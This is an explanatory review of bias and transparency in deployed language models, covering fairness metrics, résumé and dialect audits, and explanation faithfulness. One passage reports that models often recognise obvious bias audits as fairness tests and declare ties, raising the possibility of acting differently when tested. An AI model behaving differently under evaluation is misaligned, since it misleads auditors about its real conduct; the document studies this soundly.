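# The Ethics of Deploying Language Models: Reducing Bias and the Duty to Be Transparent

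## What do bias, explanation and transparency mean in a deployed language system?

A language model is a program trained on very large collections of text to predict which words follow which. Organisations now use such models on people. Some systems classify, such as a moderation filter that labels comments toxic or harmless. Others rank, such as a recruiting tool that scores two hundred résumés and passes the top twenty to a human recruiter. Others write about people, for instance by summarising a job interview. Participants in the ethical debate over these systems often demand that they not treat groups of people unequally without good reason, and that their workings be open to those with a stake in them. Many researchers and lawmakers expect openness to lead to equal treatment.

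A deployed language system involves three parties. The developer builds or trains the model, or a system based on it. The deployer, such as an employer filling vacancies, uses the system on real people. The affected person is whoever the score, label or decision is about, and may never use the system or know that it exists. A developer knows something about the training data but usually nothing about whom a given employer rejected. The employer knows who applied and what the results were, while a rejected applicant has only the rejection email.

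### Bias as a shift and bias as a wrong

The word "bias" can be neutral or imply wrongdoing. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) start with the neutral sense, deviation from a standard, and point out that the same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. In their example, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so the gender balance of both professions differed from that of the population. Whether either figure reflects a wrong depends on a moral baseline and on how the disparity arose. Danks and London add that a system can be statistically biased but morally unbiased, since a developer might deliberately train it on data that misdescribe the present population so that its outputs do not perpetuate an unjust status quo.

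A measured difference in a language model's outputs between groups is evidence of unfair bias, but showing that it wrongs anyone takes further argument. Sometimes the outputs should differ. American law makes men but not women liable to the military draft, so a model that gives both the same answer about their liability is mistaken. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise when a difference between groups matters. They tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias may make models worse at this. A follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), traces the failures to models defaulting to treating everyone the same when a judgement is complicated. Models did better when the researchers had them identify the relevant difference before deciding. In hiring, though, sex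 and race seldom bear on the job, so a difference in outputs between those groups is suspect from the start.

Researchers commonly distinguish harms of allocation, where a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly, from harms of representation, where it demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to acknowledge that it exists. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, used this distinction to sort 146 papers on bias in language systems. Thirty gave allocational harm as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on stereotyping often said the damage would eventually appear in résumé filtering, but did not measure any résumé filter. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why, and to treat representational harm as bad in itself.

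*Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Talat and Blodgett, 2025) extends this division to include harms of service quality, where a product works worse for some groups, and experiential harms, which affect how people feel. Voice assistants can cause both. In one experiment, they misheard Black users more often than white users, and the Black participants came away more self-conscious and with lower self-esteem. The categories overlap in practice. A moderation filter that penalises posts in African American English causes an allocational harm by shutting speakers out of a conversation, and a representational harm by marking an ordinary dialect as offensive.

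### Four measures and one example

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen 100 applicants from group A, 50 of them qualified, and 100 from group B, 25 of them qualified. In both groups, the model accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 20 of 25 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 of 50 | 15 of 75 |
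| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Qualified applicants rejected (false negative rate) | 20% | 20% |
| Unqualified applicants selected (false positive rate) | 20% | 20% |
| Selected applicants who are qualified (precision) | 80% | 57% |

Is this model fair? Three standard measures of group fairness, the family that compares rates between groups, give different answers.

Selection-rate parity requires the same chance of selection in each group:

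P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

The model fails the four-fifths rule, a traditional American rule of thumb that treats impact ratios under 0.80 as a warning sign. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 35/50, or 0.70. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to such fixed thresholds because they flag random variation in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. For example, if each group has ten applicants and the employer picks five from A, choosing three people from B instead of four lowers the ratio from 0.80 to 0.60, so a single person determines whether the employer passes.

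Equal error rates require that the model make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

P(rejected | qualified, A) = P(rejected | qualified, B)

P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

Here the model passes. A qualified applicant from group B has exactly the chance that a qualified applicant from group A has.

Equal precision requires that selection mean the same thing whoever receives it:

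P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B)

The model also fails this test, at 80% against 57%. An employer who notices that selected candidates from group B disappoint more often has a reason to start discounting candidates from that group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue more generally, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, that if the same score means different things in two groups, whoever uses it has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

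Tuning the model to equalize one of the three measures still leaves at least one other unequal. If the model keeps the 20 qualified people from group B and lets through only 5 unqualified ones, precision for that group rises to 80%. But unqualified applicants then pass at a rate of 6.7% in group B and 20% in group A, and the impact ratio drops to 0.50. If it instead selects 50 people from each group to equalize selection rates, at least half of those selected from group B will be unqualified, however good the model, because that group has only 25 qualified applicants.

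### Why the measures conflict

The trouble comes from the base rates, the share of each group that is qualified. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity that ties the quantities together. Write p for the base rate, PPV for precision, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group B in the table, p is 0.25, so the first factor is 1/3. The second is 15/20 and the third is 0.8, and their product is 0.20, the group's false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different values of p, the right-hand side differs between them, and so must the false positive rate. Unless a model predicts perfectly, it therefore cannot have equal precision and equal rates of both errors across groups with different base rates.

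Chouldechova's paper sought to settle a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The vendor replied that the score had equal precision for both races. Both were right, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Florida data reoffended, and when base rates differ that much, a score with equal precision must have unequal error rates.

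Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Their first condition is calibration: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.6, about 60% should turn out positive. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same is true of people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so it would still apply if a panel of human recruiters replaced the model.

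These criteria can be partly reconciled. *Fairness Metrics* (2020), which compares them, notes that a system can have equal precision across groups and select the same share of qualified people from each, if its false positive rates are allowed to differ. The first repair above does this, with false positive rates of 6.7% and 20%. Someone has to judge whether that difference is acceptable, and the judgment can't be made by statistics alone because fairness, in Chouldechova's words, is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one."

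Error rates and precision also depend on a trustworthy record of who was qualified, and the lack of one may be a worse problem in hiring than in the courts. In the risk-score debate, "reoffending" meant a new arrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. An employer's record of good hires may come from managers' ratings. If those managers underrated group B, the figure of 25 is itself a product of bias, and the model's error rates are equal only relative to a skewed standard. Selection-rate parity does not need such a record. An outsider can compute it from the number of applicants and selections in each group, which is a large practical advantage, but this also means that it ignores qualifications altogether.

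### Swapping the group

Group measures compare populations. A different test takes one text, changes only the group it mentions, and looks at how far the output moves. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, use it on models that detect hate speech and define individual unfairness as

IU(x) = | f(x) − mean of f(x′) |

where f is the probability that the model gives to the label it chose for the original text x, and the mean runs over versions x′ that mention each of the other groups. Say a model calls a comment about Muslims toxic with probability 0.70, and gives 0.40 and 0.60 to the same comment about Christians and Jews. The mean of the two is 0.50, so individual unfairness is 0.20.

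A model can have low individual unfairness and still be unfair to groups. The hiring model in the table could ignore group membership, score zero on individual unfairness, and still have an impact ratio of 0.70. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues found that one kind of fairness improved while the other worsened when they retrained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, on extra copies of its training texts with the groups swapped. For race, average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap in false positive rates between comments about Black and white people grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap in false negative rates grew from 10.0 to 18.5. A model can also select groups at equal rates while treating individuals unfairly. Ferrara describes one that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two effects cancel.

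The swap test can also miss bias because it changes only the words that name the group and leaves proxies in place. Proxies are features, such as a college name or a turn of phrase, that carry information about a protected attribute like race, sex or religion without naming it. Counterfactual fairness, a stricter standard that Ferrara also sets out, requires that the decision stay the same if the person's attribute, and everything that follows from it, had been different. Applying this standard requires a causal model of what would have followed, which is hard to build for a whole résumé.

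A developer also cannot simply hide the attribute. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) imagine a story about Alice, who finds it easy to travel in South America because she grew up in Portugal. Without the country, the story no longer makes sense, because its point is that she speaks the language of Brazil. They conclude more broadly that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the rigorous sense across all its uses, since each population and task brings its own requirements. They also warn that a system built from fair components may still be unfair. This is a good reason to measure the deployed system on its particular task and applicants, and to distrust any certificate of fairness for the underlying model.

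### Four things called transparency

"Transparency" is about as slippery as "bias". In its simplest form it means notice: the employer tells applicants that software will score their résumés. Notice reveals nothing about how the scoring works, but a person who does not know about the system cannot ask about it or contest it. (When a deployer must give notice is a matter for the law, which differs from place to place.)

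Documentation describes the system as a whole, mostly for deployers, auditors and regulators. Talat and Blodgett list the usual formats, including datasheets for datasets and model cards for models. In practice, documentation gives little detail about what matters most, even when a model is partly open. Anthis and colleagues point to Llama, a Meta model whose internal parameters anyone can download but whose training data the public knows little about.

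An explanation, in the narrower sense, is an account of why a system gave a particular output, written for a particular audience. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies three forms. Highlights mark the input words that contributed most to the output, and usually come from attribution methods, which score each word's contribution. Free-text explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

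Interpretability is the study of how a model turns inputs into outputs, including what happens inside it. It is mainly for researchers, who might find that a model represents an applicant's sex internally even when the résumé omits it. Some writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. This is one source of confusion, because a description of a model's internals is of little use to a rejected applicant.

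If the model rejects a qualified applicant from group B, she learns from the notice that a model was involved. A model card might report the model's accuracy on some test set. An explanation might cite a lack of management experience, and that might be true. None of these would include the ratio of 0.70 unless somebody had counted outcomes across all 200 applicants and published the result. Such a count is an audit, a systematic test of outcomes across groups or across altered inputs, and it can be done without explaining individual decisions.

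### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can also be wrong about the model, and a reader will often have no way to notice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Earlier work had tended to conflate the two. Suppose a model marks a candidate down because of the name of a women's college, but the accompanying text cites limited leadership experience. A recruiter would probably accept that explanation even though it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a risk prediction with its explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They call a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome in that case.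 A judge given no explanation might have stayed wary of the prediction.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot show whether it is faithful, because someone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Sun therefore treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a third property.

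Measuring an explanation's faithfulness requires testing the model itself. A common test removes the words that the explanation ranks as most important and checks whether the model's decision changes. No single test is generally accepted. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers tend to be more plausible than faithful, partly because training on human ratings may reduce faithfulness.

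Any explanation simplifies, so perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. For bias, the question is narrower still, namely whether the explanation includes the factor that may be causing the bias. An explanation could accurately report nine of the ten factors that affected a candidate's score, omit the college name, and still do rather well on most general measures of faithfulness.

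## How unequally do language systems treat people?

A paired-input audit extends the swap test to names, colleges and other group markers. The two inputs differ only in the marker, so any consistent difference in the outputs must come from it. An auditor can therefore find out whether a college name lowers a candidate's score without asking for an explanation.

Economists first used the method on human employers. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger version in 2022, with about 83,000 applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points in that study.

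Language models are easier to test for bias than employers are. An employer who receives the same résumé under two names may well notice, but a researcher can give a model each version in a separate request and repeat the test thousands of times.

### Names on résumés

The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes one of the best-known early audits, by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan. They put 120 first names on more than 550 real résumés and had three models rank the résumés for over 500 job listings. These were embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers and rank résumés by how close they lie to the job description. The models favored white-associated names 85% of the time and Black-associated names 9%. They favored men's names 52% of the time and women's names 11%. These percentages measure how often the models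 favored a group, not how strongly. Black men did worst, which an audit of race alone or sex alone would have missed. The models never preferred their names to white men's, and they preferred Black women's names to Black men's 67% of the time, compared with 15% for the reverse.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 chat models whether to offer phone interviews to 24,024 pairs of candidates, each pair with one Black name and one white name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. It made the same decision for both candidates in the other 94% of pairs. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly what Kline and colleagues found among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01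 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 résumés under different names or pronouns and asked, in separate requests, how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. The models were 14.46% more likely to recommend hiring women than men, but most of them recommended lower pay for women. The largest gap, 89 cents for women for every dollar for men, came from one model, with one prompt, in one industry. Across all industries, that model's gap was under 3 cents. The paper builds on a 2024 thesis and tests models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

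Keita and colleagues found a similar pay gap in five models, some of them newer. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, and had the models estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. The versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and a man a "technical" one, because the researchers wanted to imitate how people often describe men and women. When they tested the two cues separately on 300 résumés, male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Much of the gap therefore came from wording, which would remain if an employer removed the names.

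### Résumés without names

Many employers remove names from résumés. To test whether this helps, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore and added only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One candidate might speak Mandarin and build computers, while another speaks Malay and volunteers at a mosque. They made five variations of each résumé for every combination of four ethnic groups and two sexes, or 4,000 in total. Eighteen models then compared these altered résumés with the originals or scored them from 1 to 100.

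The models could infer ethnicity from these proxies almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. Résumés with markers of Chinese and white men tended to rank highest, and those with markers of Malay and Indian women were among the lowest. In the head-to-head comparisons, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Asking the models for a short rationale before the verdict widened the average gap slightly, to 7.2 points, though some models improved.

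The skills that hobbies suggest probably do not fully explain the models' preferences, though a robotics club might be a reasonable point in favour of an engineer. When only the stated language differed, the Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models that Tan and colleagues tested, even though none of the jobs required a particular language. The markers were deliberately stereotypical, so the study shows that models respond to such cues, but not how often real résumés contain cues as strong.

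### Models that prefer their own writing

An applicant's choice of writing software can matter too. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models write new opening summaries for 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Each of nine models then chose between its own summary and the human one. After controlling for writing quality, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This figure is the difference between two probabilities, so 82% means that GPT-4o would choose its own version about 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times. In the three models that the researchers checked against human judges, the preference persisted even where the judges thought the human summary was better.

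Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in which ten résumés competed for four interviews. Applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview, depending on the occupation. The real advantage may be smaller, since the models in the main experiment were given only the summaries, and a recruiter's system would normally process the whole résumé. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were weaker and less consistent.

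An audit by race and sex would not test for a model's preference for its own writing, because using a chatbot is not a protected attribute. This bias could still add to inequality between groups if some have less access to the right software. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text reduced its self-preference only from 82% to 61%. Taking a majority vote among GPT-4o and two small models reduced it to 30%.

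### Dialect

Of all the proxies, dialect seems to produce the largest effects. African American English has consistent grammatical rules, such as using "be" for habitual actions. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed that language models are biased against its speakers because of their dialect. The same models described African Americans in comparatively positive terms when the text mentioned race openly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) suggests some possible causes in training. Filters remove much African American English from the training data, and reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often give it lower scores.

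Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models on 35 short texts, each written in both African American English and standard English. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable in the African American English version, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. Eighteen were more likely to call that version toxic, by an average of 9.1 points. In a separate experiment, all 19 rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points.

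The fact that employers expect standard English in applications might justify part of the hireability gap, but it cannot justify the toxicity gap, because the two versions of each message had the same content. Törnberg's set of texts is small, but a much larger later study found a similar bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The African American versions generally did worse, and the gap grew when the models saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. Retraining another model to give both versions the same scores narrowed the gap on some traits and widened it on others.

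### Why the direction differs

The most popular explanation for the reversal on names is that developers have trained against the bias people were looking for. Models first learn to imitate text, including its prejudices, and developers then train them further to behave acceptably. Gao and colleagues suggest that this second stage overcorrected in 2024 and has since moved some models closer to neutral. Törnberg adds that a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" is easy to spot but a penalty for dialect is harder to trace, so developers would correct the first and leave the second. This fits the results on names and dialect fairly well, and it may also explain why Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models, which don't produce answers for people to rate, still favoured white names.

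None of these studies tests the explanation directly, though, and the year of release can't fully explain the differences. Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023. Two of their Llama models came out four months apart in 2024, and one favoured Black names by 3.01 points while the other showed no significant gap. Gerszberg and colleagues found a preference for women in models as old as GPT-3.5.

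Bias also depends on the task and the prompt. A model can favour women in hiring recommendations and men in salary recommendations. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates appeared when the prompt included realistic details about the job.

Asking for a ranking instead of separate scores changed the result for dialect, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no such reversal for names. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering job applications, loans and emergency care, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Black-named job applicants scored only 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. In the rankings, being first on the list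 mattered at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

Some published disagreements may therefore come from the audits themselves. At one point, Vohra and Ravikiran's own data seemed to show that rewording the instructions produced a 0.32-point penalty for Black names. But the two groups had received different applications, and the effect fell to 0.01 points when they compared matching ones.

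They also found that models can identify an obvious audit. Given four identical applications under different names, the models always declared a tie, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a bias or fairness test 89% of the time. But they also declared a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Still, a perfect result on such a test is weak evidence of fairness.

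### From the laboratory to a real employer

Most of these audits use general-purpose models with prompts the researchers wrote. A commercial product may use another model, add its own rules, or extract a list of skills before any model processes the résumé. Wilson and Caliskan say outsiders can only approximate such systems because the vendors keep them private. For example, none of these audits tested software from Workday, a vendor now facing a class action over alleged discrimination.

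In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, a study from the European freelance marketplace Malt, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model the platform uses, on 172,800 combinations of artificial profiles and projects. Female and Arabic names barely changed the average score, but the model weighed some qualifications differently. On a ten-point scale, too little experience lowered scores by 0.071 points less for men with Arabic names than for men with European names, while having no reputation on the platform lowered them by 0.068 points more. Opposite effects can cancel in an average, as in Ferrara's example, though these are small compared with the general penalty of 2.25 points for inexperience. Demographic characteristics had more weight in a preliminary test that used rankings.

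Paired inputs also leave out how real applicants differ. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed the names from about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs and compared results by candidates' self-reported race and sex. The lowest impact ratio by race ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 across nine general-purpose models, and nearly all failed the four-fifths rule. The researchers work for Eightfold, which has a competing product, and they report a ratio of 0.957 for that product.

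These ratios are consistent with the small gaps in the paired audits. For GPT-4o, the ratio of 0.774 compares Native American applicants with Asian applicants, while the selection rate for Black applicants was 96% of the white rate. Such differences may reflect proxies in the résumés, real differences in qualifications, or both, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone. Anzenberg and colleagues counted every score at or above the median as a selection. An employer who interviews only the top 5% could see quite different ratios from the same scores.

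None of this shows who gets the job, either. Recruiters may follow a model's ranking, ignore it, or overrule it more often for some groups than for others. To measure that, an auditor needs the employer's records of who applied, what the system recommended and whom the recruiters chose.

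## Why is explaining a model expected to make it fairer?

An audit can show an employer that its model favours one group, but not what to change. Many researchers hope that explanations will show this. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave an early version of the argument. Nobody can list in advance every way in which a credit-scoring system might discriminate, so nobody can test for all of them. But if the system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether the reasoning is sound. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) argues more strongly that without explainability, it is hard to contest a model's decisions or to tell whether it is perpetuating stereotypes. Ferrara also reports a legal motive, since applicants may need disclosure and an explanation to bring a discrimination case.

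### Four steps from explanation to fairness

The argument usually goes unstated, but it seems to have four steps:

1. An explanation shows which features of the input the model uses.
2. Someone recognises that one of these features is improper.
3. That person has the power to do something about it.
4. The correction makes outcomes fairer.

Suppose a model that screens job applicants gives lower scores to graduates of a women's college. An explanation of the scores highlights the college's name, and a recruiter objects. The developer then retrains the model without college names, and more qualified women get interviews. Each step depends on assumptions that may be false.

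An explanation can reveal a feature that causes bias only if the explanation is faithful and someone looks at the right case. Most explanation methods for language systems deal with one input at a time. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* that users must therefore choose which inputs to examine, and so must already suspect a particular bias. Some biases also don't show up in any word of the input. For example, a privacy technique used in training can reduce a model's accuracy most for underrepresented groups.

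To recognise an improper feature, a reviewer needs a standard of what is improper and enough knowledge to apply it. Balkır and colleagues imagine a hate speech filter that wrongly flags posts containing slurs that a community has reclaimed. A reviewer who doesn't know about this usage will see a highlighted slur and think the filter was right.

The people who might see the explanation have unequal power to act on it. A rejected applicant can complain, and a recruiter can overrule a single decision, but usually only the developer can change the model.

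Finally, removing a feature makes a model fairer only if it also removes the disparity. A model that is no longer given the college's name may get the same information from a sports team or a street address. Corrections can also have side effects, as when retraining BERT improved individual fairness but worsened group fairness.

### Seven claims in 175 articles

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 articles from 2016 to September 2022 and sorted their claims about fairness into seven types. It distinguishes observing unfairness from changing it, because finding out that a model relies on sex does not stop it from doing so. It also distinguishes formal fairness, which metrics such as the impact ratio capture, from perceived fairness.

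| Claimed benefit of explanation | Observing or changing? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| It helps to achieve fairness in general | Unspecified | Fairness has several conflicting meanings |
| It lets people report on formal fairness | Observing | Ignoring a protected attribute does not guarantee equal outcomes |
| It lets people analyse the sources of unfairness | Observing | The analysis presupposes a disputable definition of discrimination |
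| It lets people reduce formal unfairness | Changing | Suppressing group differences can make outcomes worse |
| It informs people's judgement of fairness | Observing | Explanations can mislead, by accident or by design |
| It improves people's perception of fairness | Changing opinions of the system | People may come to trust an unfair system |
| It lets people apply their own notions of fairness | Changing | Common explanations do not give people the cues they need |

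The claim about reporting is the most popular, with about 60 supporting works and ten critical ones. Some of the supporting works treat a low weight on race or sex as proof that selection rates are equal, but the hiring example shows that the rates can differ even when the weight is low. If base rates differ, a model may even have to use group membership to equalise selection rates.

Methods for analysing the sources of discrimination often count a decision as discriminatory only if changing the person's sex and nothing else would change the decision. Deck and colleagues cite the objection that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means socially, so this comparison may not describe a real person.

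Attempts to reduce unfairness can go wrong because the same feature may mean different things in different groups. Richer students can pay for coaching and retake a standardised test, so a given score may predict college success differently for them than for poorer students. A model that has each student's group as an input can adjust for this. If a developer sees from an explanation that the model uses this input and removes it, the model may apply the pattern that fits the majority to everyone.

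The objections about judgement and perception concern people's motives as well as their mistakes. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by John-Mathews suggesting that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to expose unfairness, because it draws the fewest complaints. In other experiments, people judged fairness mainly by whether the outcome favoured them, and explanations could make a model seem fairer even when the scenario had led participants to expect an unfair one. Deck and colleagues would prefer explanations that make people think well of a system only when it is fair.

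Only 29 of the 175 articles studied human subjects, while 84 evaluated machine-learning methods or frameworks on data. The articles therefore offer little evidence for an argument that depends on people noticing a bias and acting on it. Later experiments on reviewers have tested this more directly.

### Is explanation necessary or sufficient?

Some of the articles call explanation a precondition for fairness, and others say it can guarantee fairness. Neither is true in general.

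*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to equalise error rates without explaining the model. The method adjusts only the cut-offs that turn the model's scores into decisions. It needs only the scores, each person's group and a record of who turned out to be qualified. Suppose an employer's cut-off of 70 selects 80% of qualified applicants from group A and 60% from group B. The employer can lower the cut-off for group B until it also selects 80% of that group's qualified applicants. Equalising false positive rates too may require choosing at random between two cut-offs for some applicants. The error rates for everyone can then be no better than the model can achieve for the group it predicts worst. The employer also has to use different cut-offs for different groups, which employment law may not allow.

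Measuring a disparity doesn't require an explanation either. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), researchers trained a toxicity classifier to work less well for a marginalised group than for white people, then audited it using only the scores it returned. The gap they built in was about 0.14 in AUC, the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this kind of access, partly because the results are bound to reflect how the system behaves, which explanations are not guaranteed to do.

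One could reply that fairness also depends on how a decision is made, and that a decision made for a bad reason wrongs the applicant even when error rates are equal. Balkır and colleagues see a gap between two fields here, because most fairness measures assess outcomes, while interest in explanations comes from a concern with procedure. Explanations are therefore more useful to someone who wants a fair procedure than to someone who wants equal error rates. But a paired-input audit can also expose some procedural faults, such as a decision that depended on the applicant's name.

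Explaining a model is not sufficient to make it fair. An employer could publish a rule that rejects everyone from group B, and the rule would be easy to understand but still unfair. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a model can itself cause unfairness. They define simplifying as putting applicants who differ into one category and giving them all the category's average score. If one group is disadvantaged and a category mixes applicants of different quality, some more complex rule will admit both better applicants and more applicants from the disadvantaged group.

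They give the example of a college that stops reading essays. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged applicants have identical grades, and that 60 of the advantaged and 30 of the disadvantaged wrote strong essays. If the college ignores the essays and fills 30 places by lottery, it will admit on average 15 disadvantaged applicants and 13.5 strong writers. Admitting the 30 disadvantaged strong writers instead would raise both numbers to 30. But this rule uses group membership, and the theorem does not imply that reading everyone's essay would do as well. If the college read every essay and held a lottery among all 90 strong writers, it would admit on average only 10 disadvantaged applicants.

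Simplification also gives the college a new reason to discriminate. If it doesn't read the essays, it knows only that 60% of the advantaged group and 30% of the other group write well, so if it wants good writers it will prefer applicants from the advantaged group. If it had read the essays, knowing an applicant's group would have added nothing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a similar pattern in Agan and Starr's field experiment on hiring, in which racial gaps in callbacks grew after some places barred employers from asking about criminal records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem covers models that discard or merge information, so it is not an argument against explaining a complex model after the fact.

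### Early tests on language systems

Although fairness is often given as a reason for explaining models, by 2022 researchers had rarely used explanations to investigate bias in language systems. Balkır and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers for work that cited common explanation methods and mentioned fairness or bias. Only "a handful" of the papers applied an explanation method to a social bias, and all but one of those did so on a few examples, for illustration. Their summary, which includes studies from outside the search, has just seven entries, almost all about hate speech and none about hiring.

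A year later, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether improving a model's fairness also improves its explainability, and vice versa. They trained classifiers to identify the occupation in 10,000 short biographies of medical workers, and which right a state had violated in 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Five of the training methods aimed at fairness, and three others aimed at explainability by making the model select a few words or paragraphs and decide from those alone. They then compared each model's accuracy on biographies of men and women, or on cases against Eastern European states and other states, and checked how well its explanations matched passages marked as relevant.

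Fairness and explainability did not improve together. On the biographies, an ordinary model's F1, a measure of accuracy, differed by 2.0 points between men and women. The most successful fairness method, which discourages overconfident predictions, halved this gap, but the model's explanations matched the human markings slightly less well (49.4% against 52.0%). On the court cases, all three explainability methods improved the match, from 48.8% to between 50.9% and 57.1%, but the gap between groups of states grew from 0.2 points to between 0.6 and 2.5.

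One part of the study follows the four-step argument more closely. Brandl and colleagues made an artificial training set in which every nurse was a woman and every surgeon was a man. The ordinary model trained on it failed to identify any male nurses because, as the explanations showed, it counted "she" towards "nurse" and "he" against it. The argument worked for this crude and obvious bias, since replacing names and gendered words with neutral ones raised the F1 score for male nurses from 0 to 61.5. But it failed at the last step on the real biographies, where the bias was less obvious and the same repair widened the gap between men and women from 2.0 to 4.2 points.

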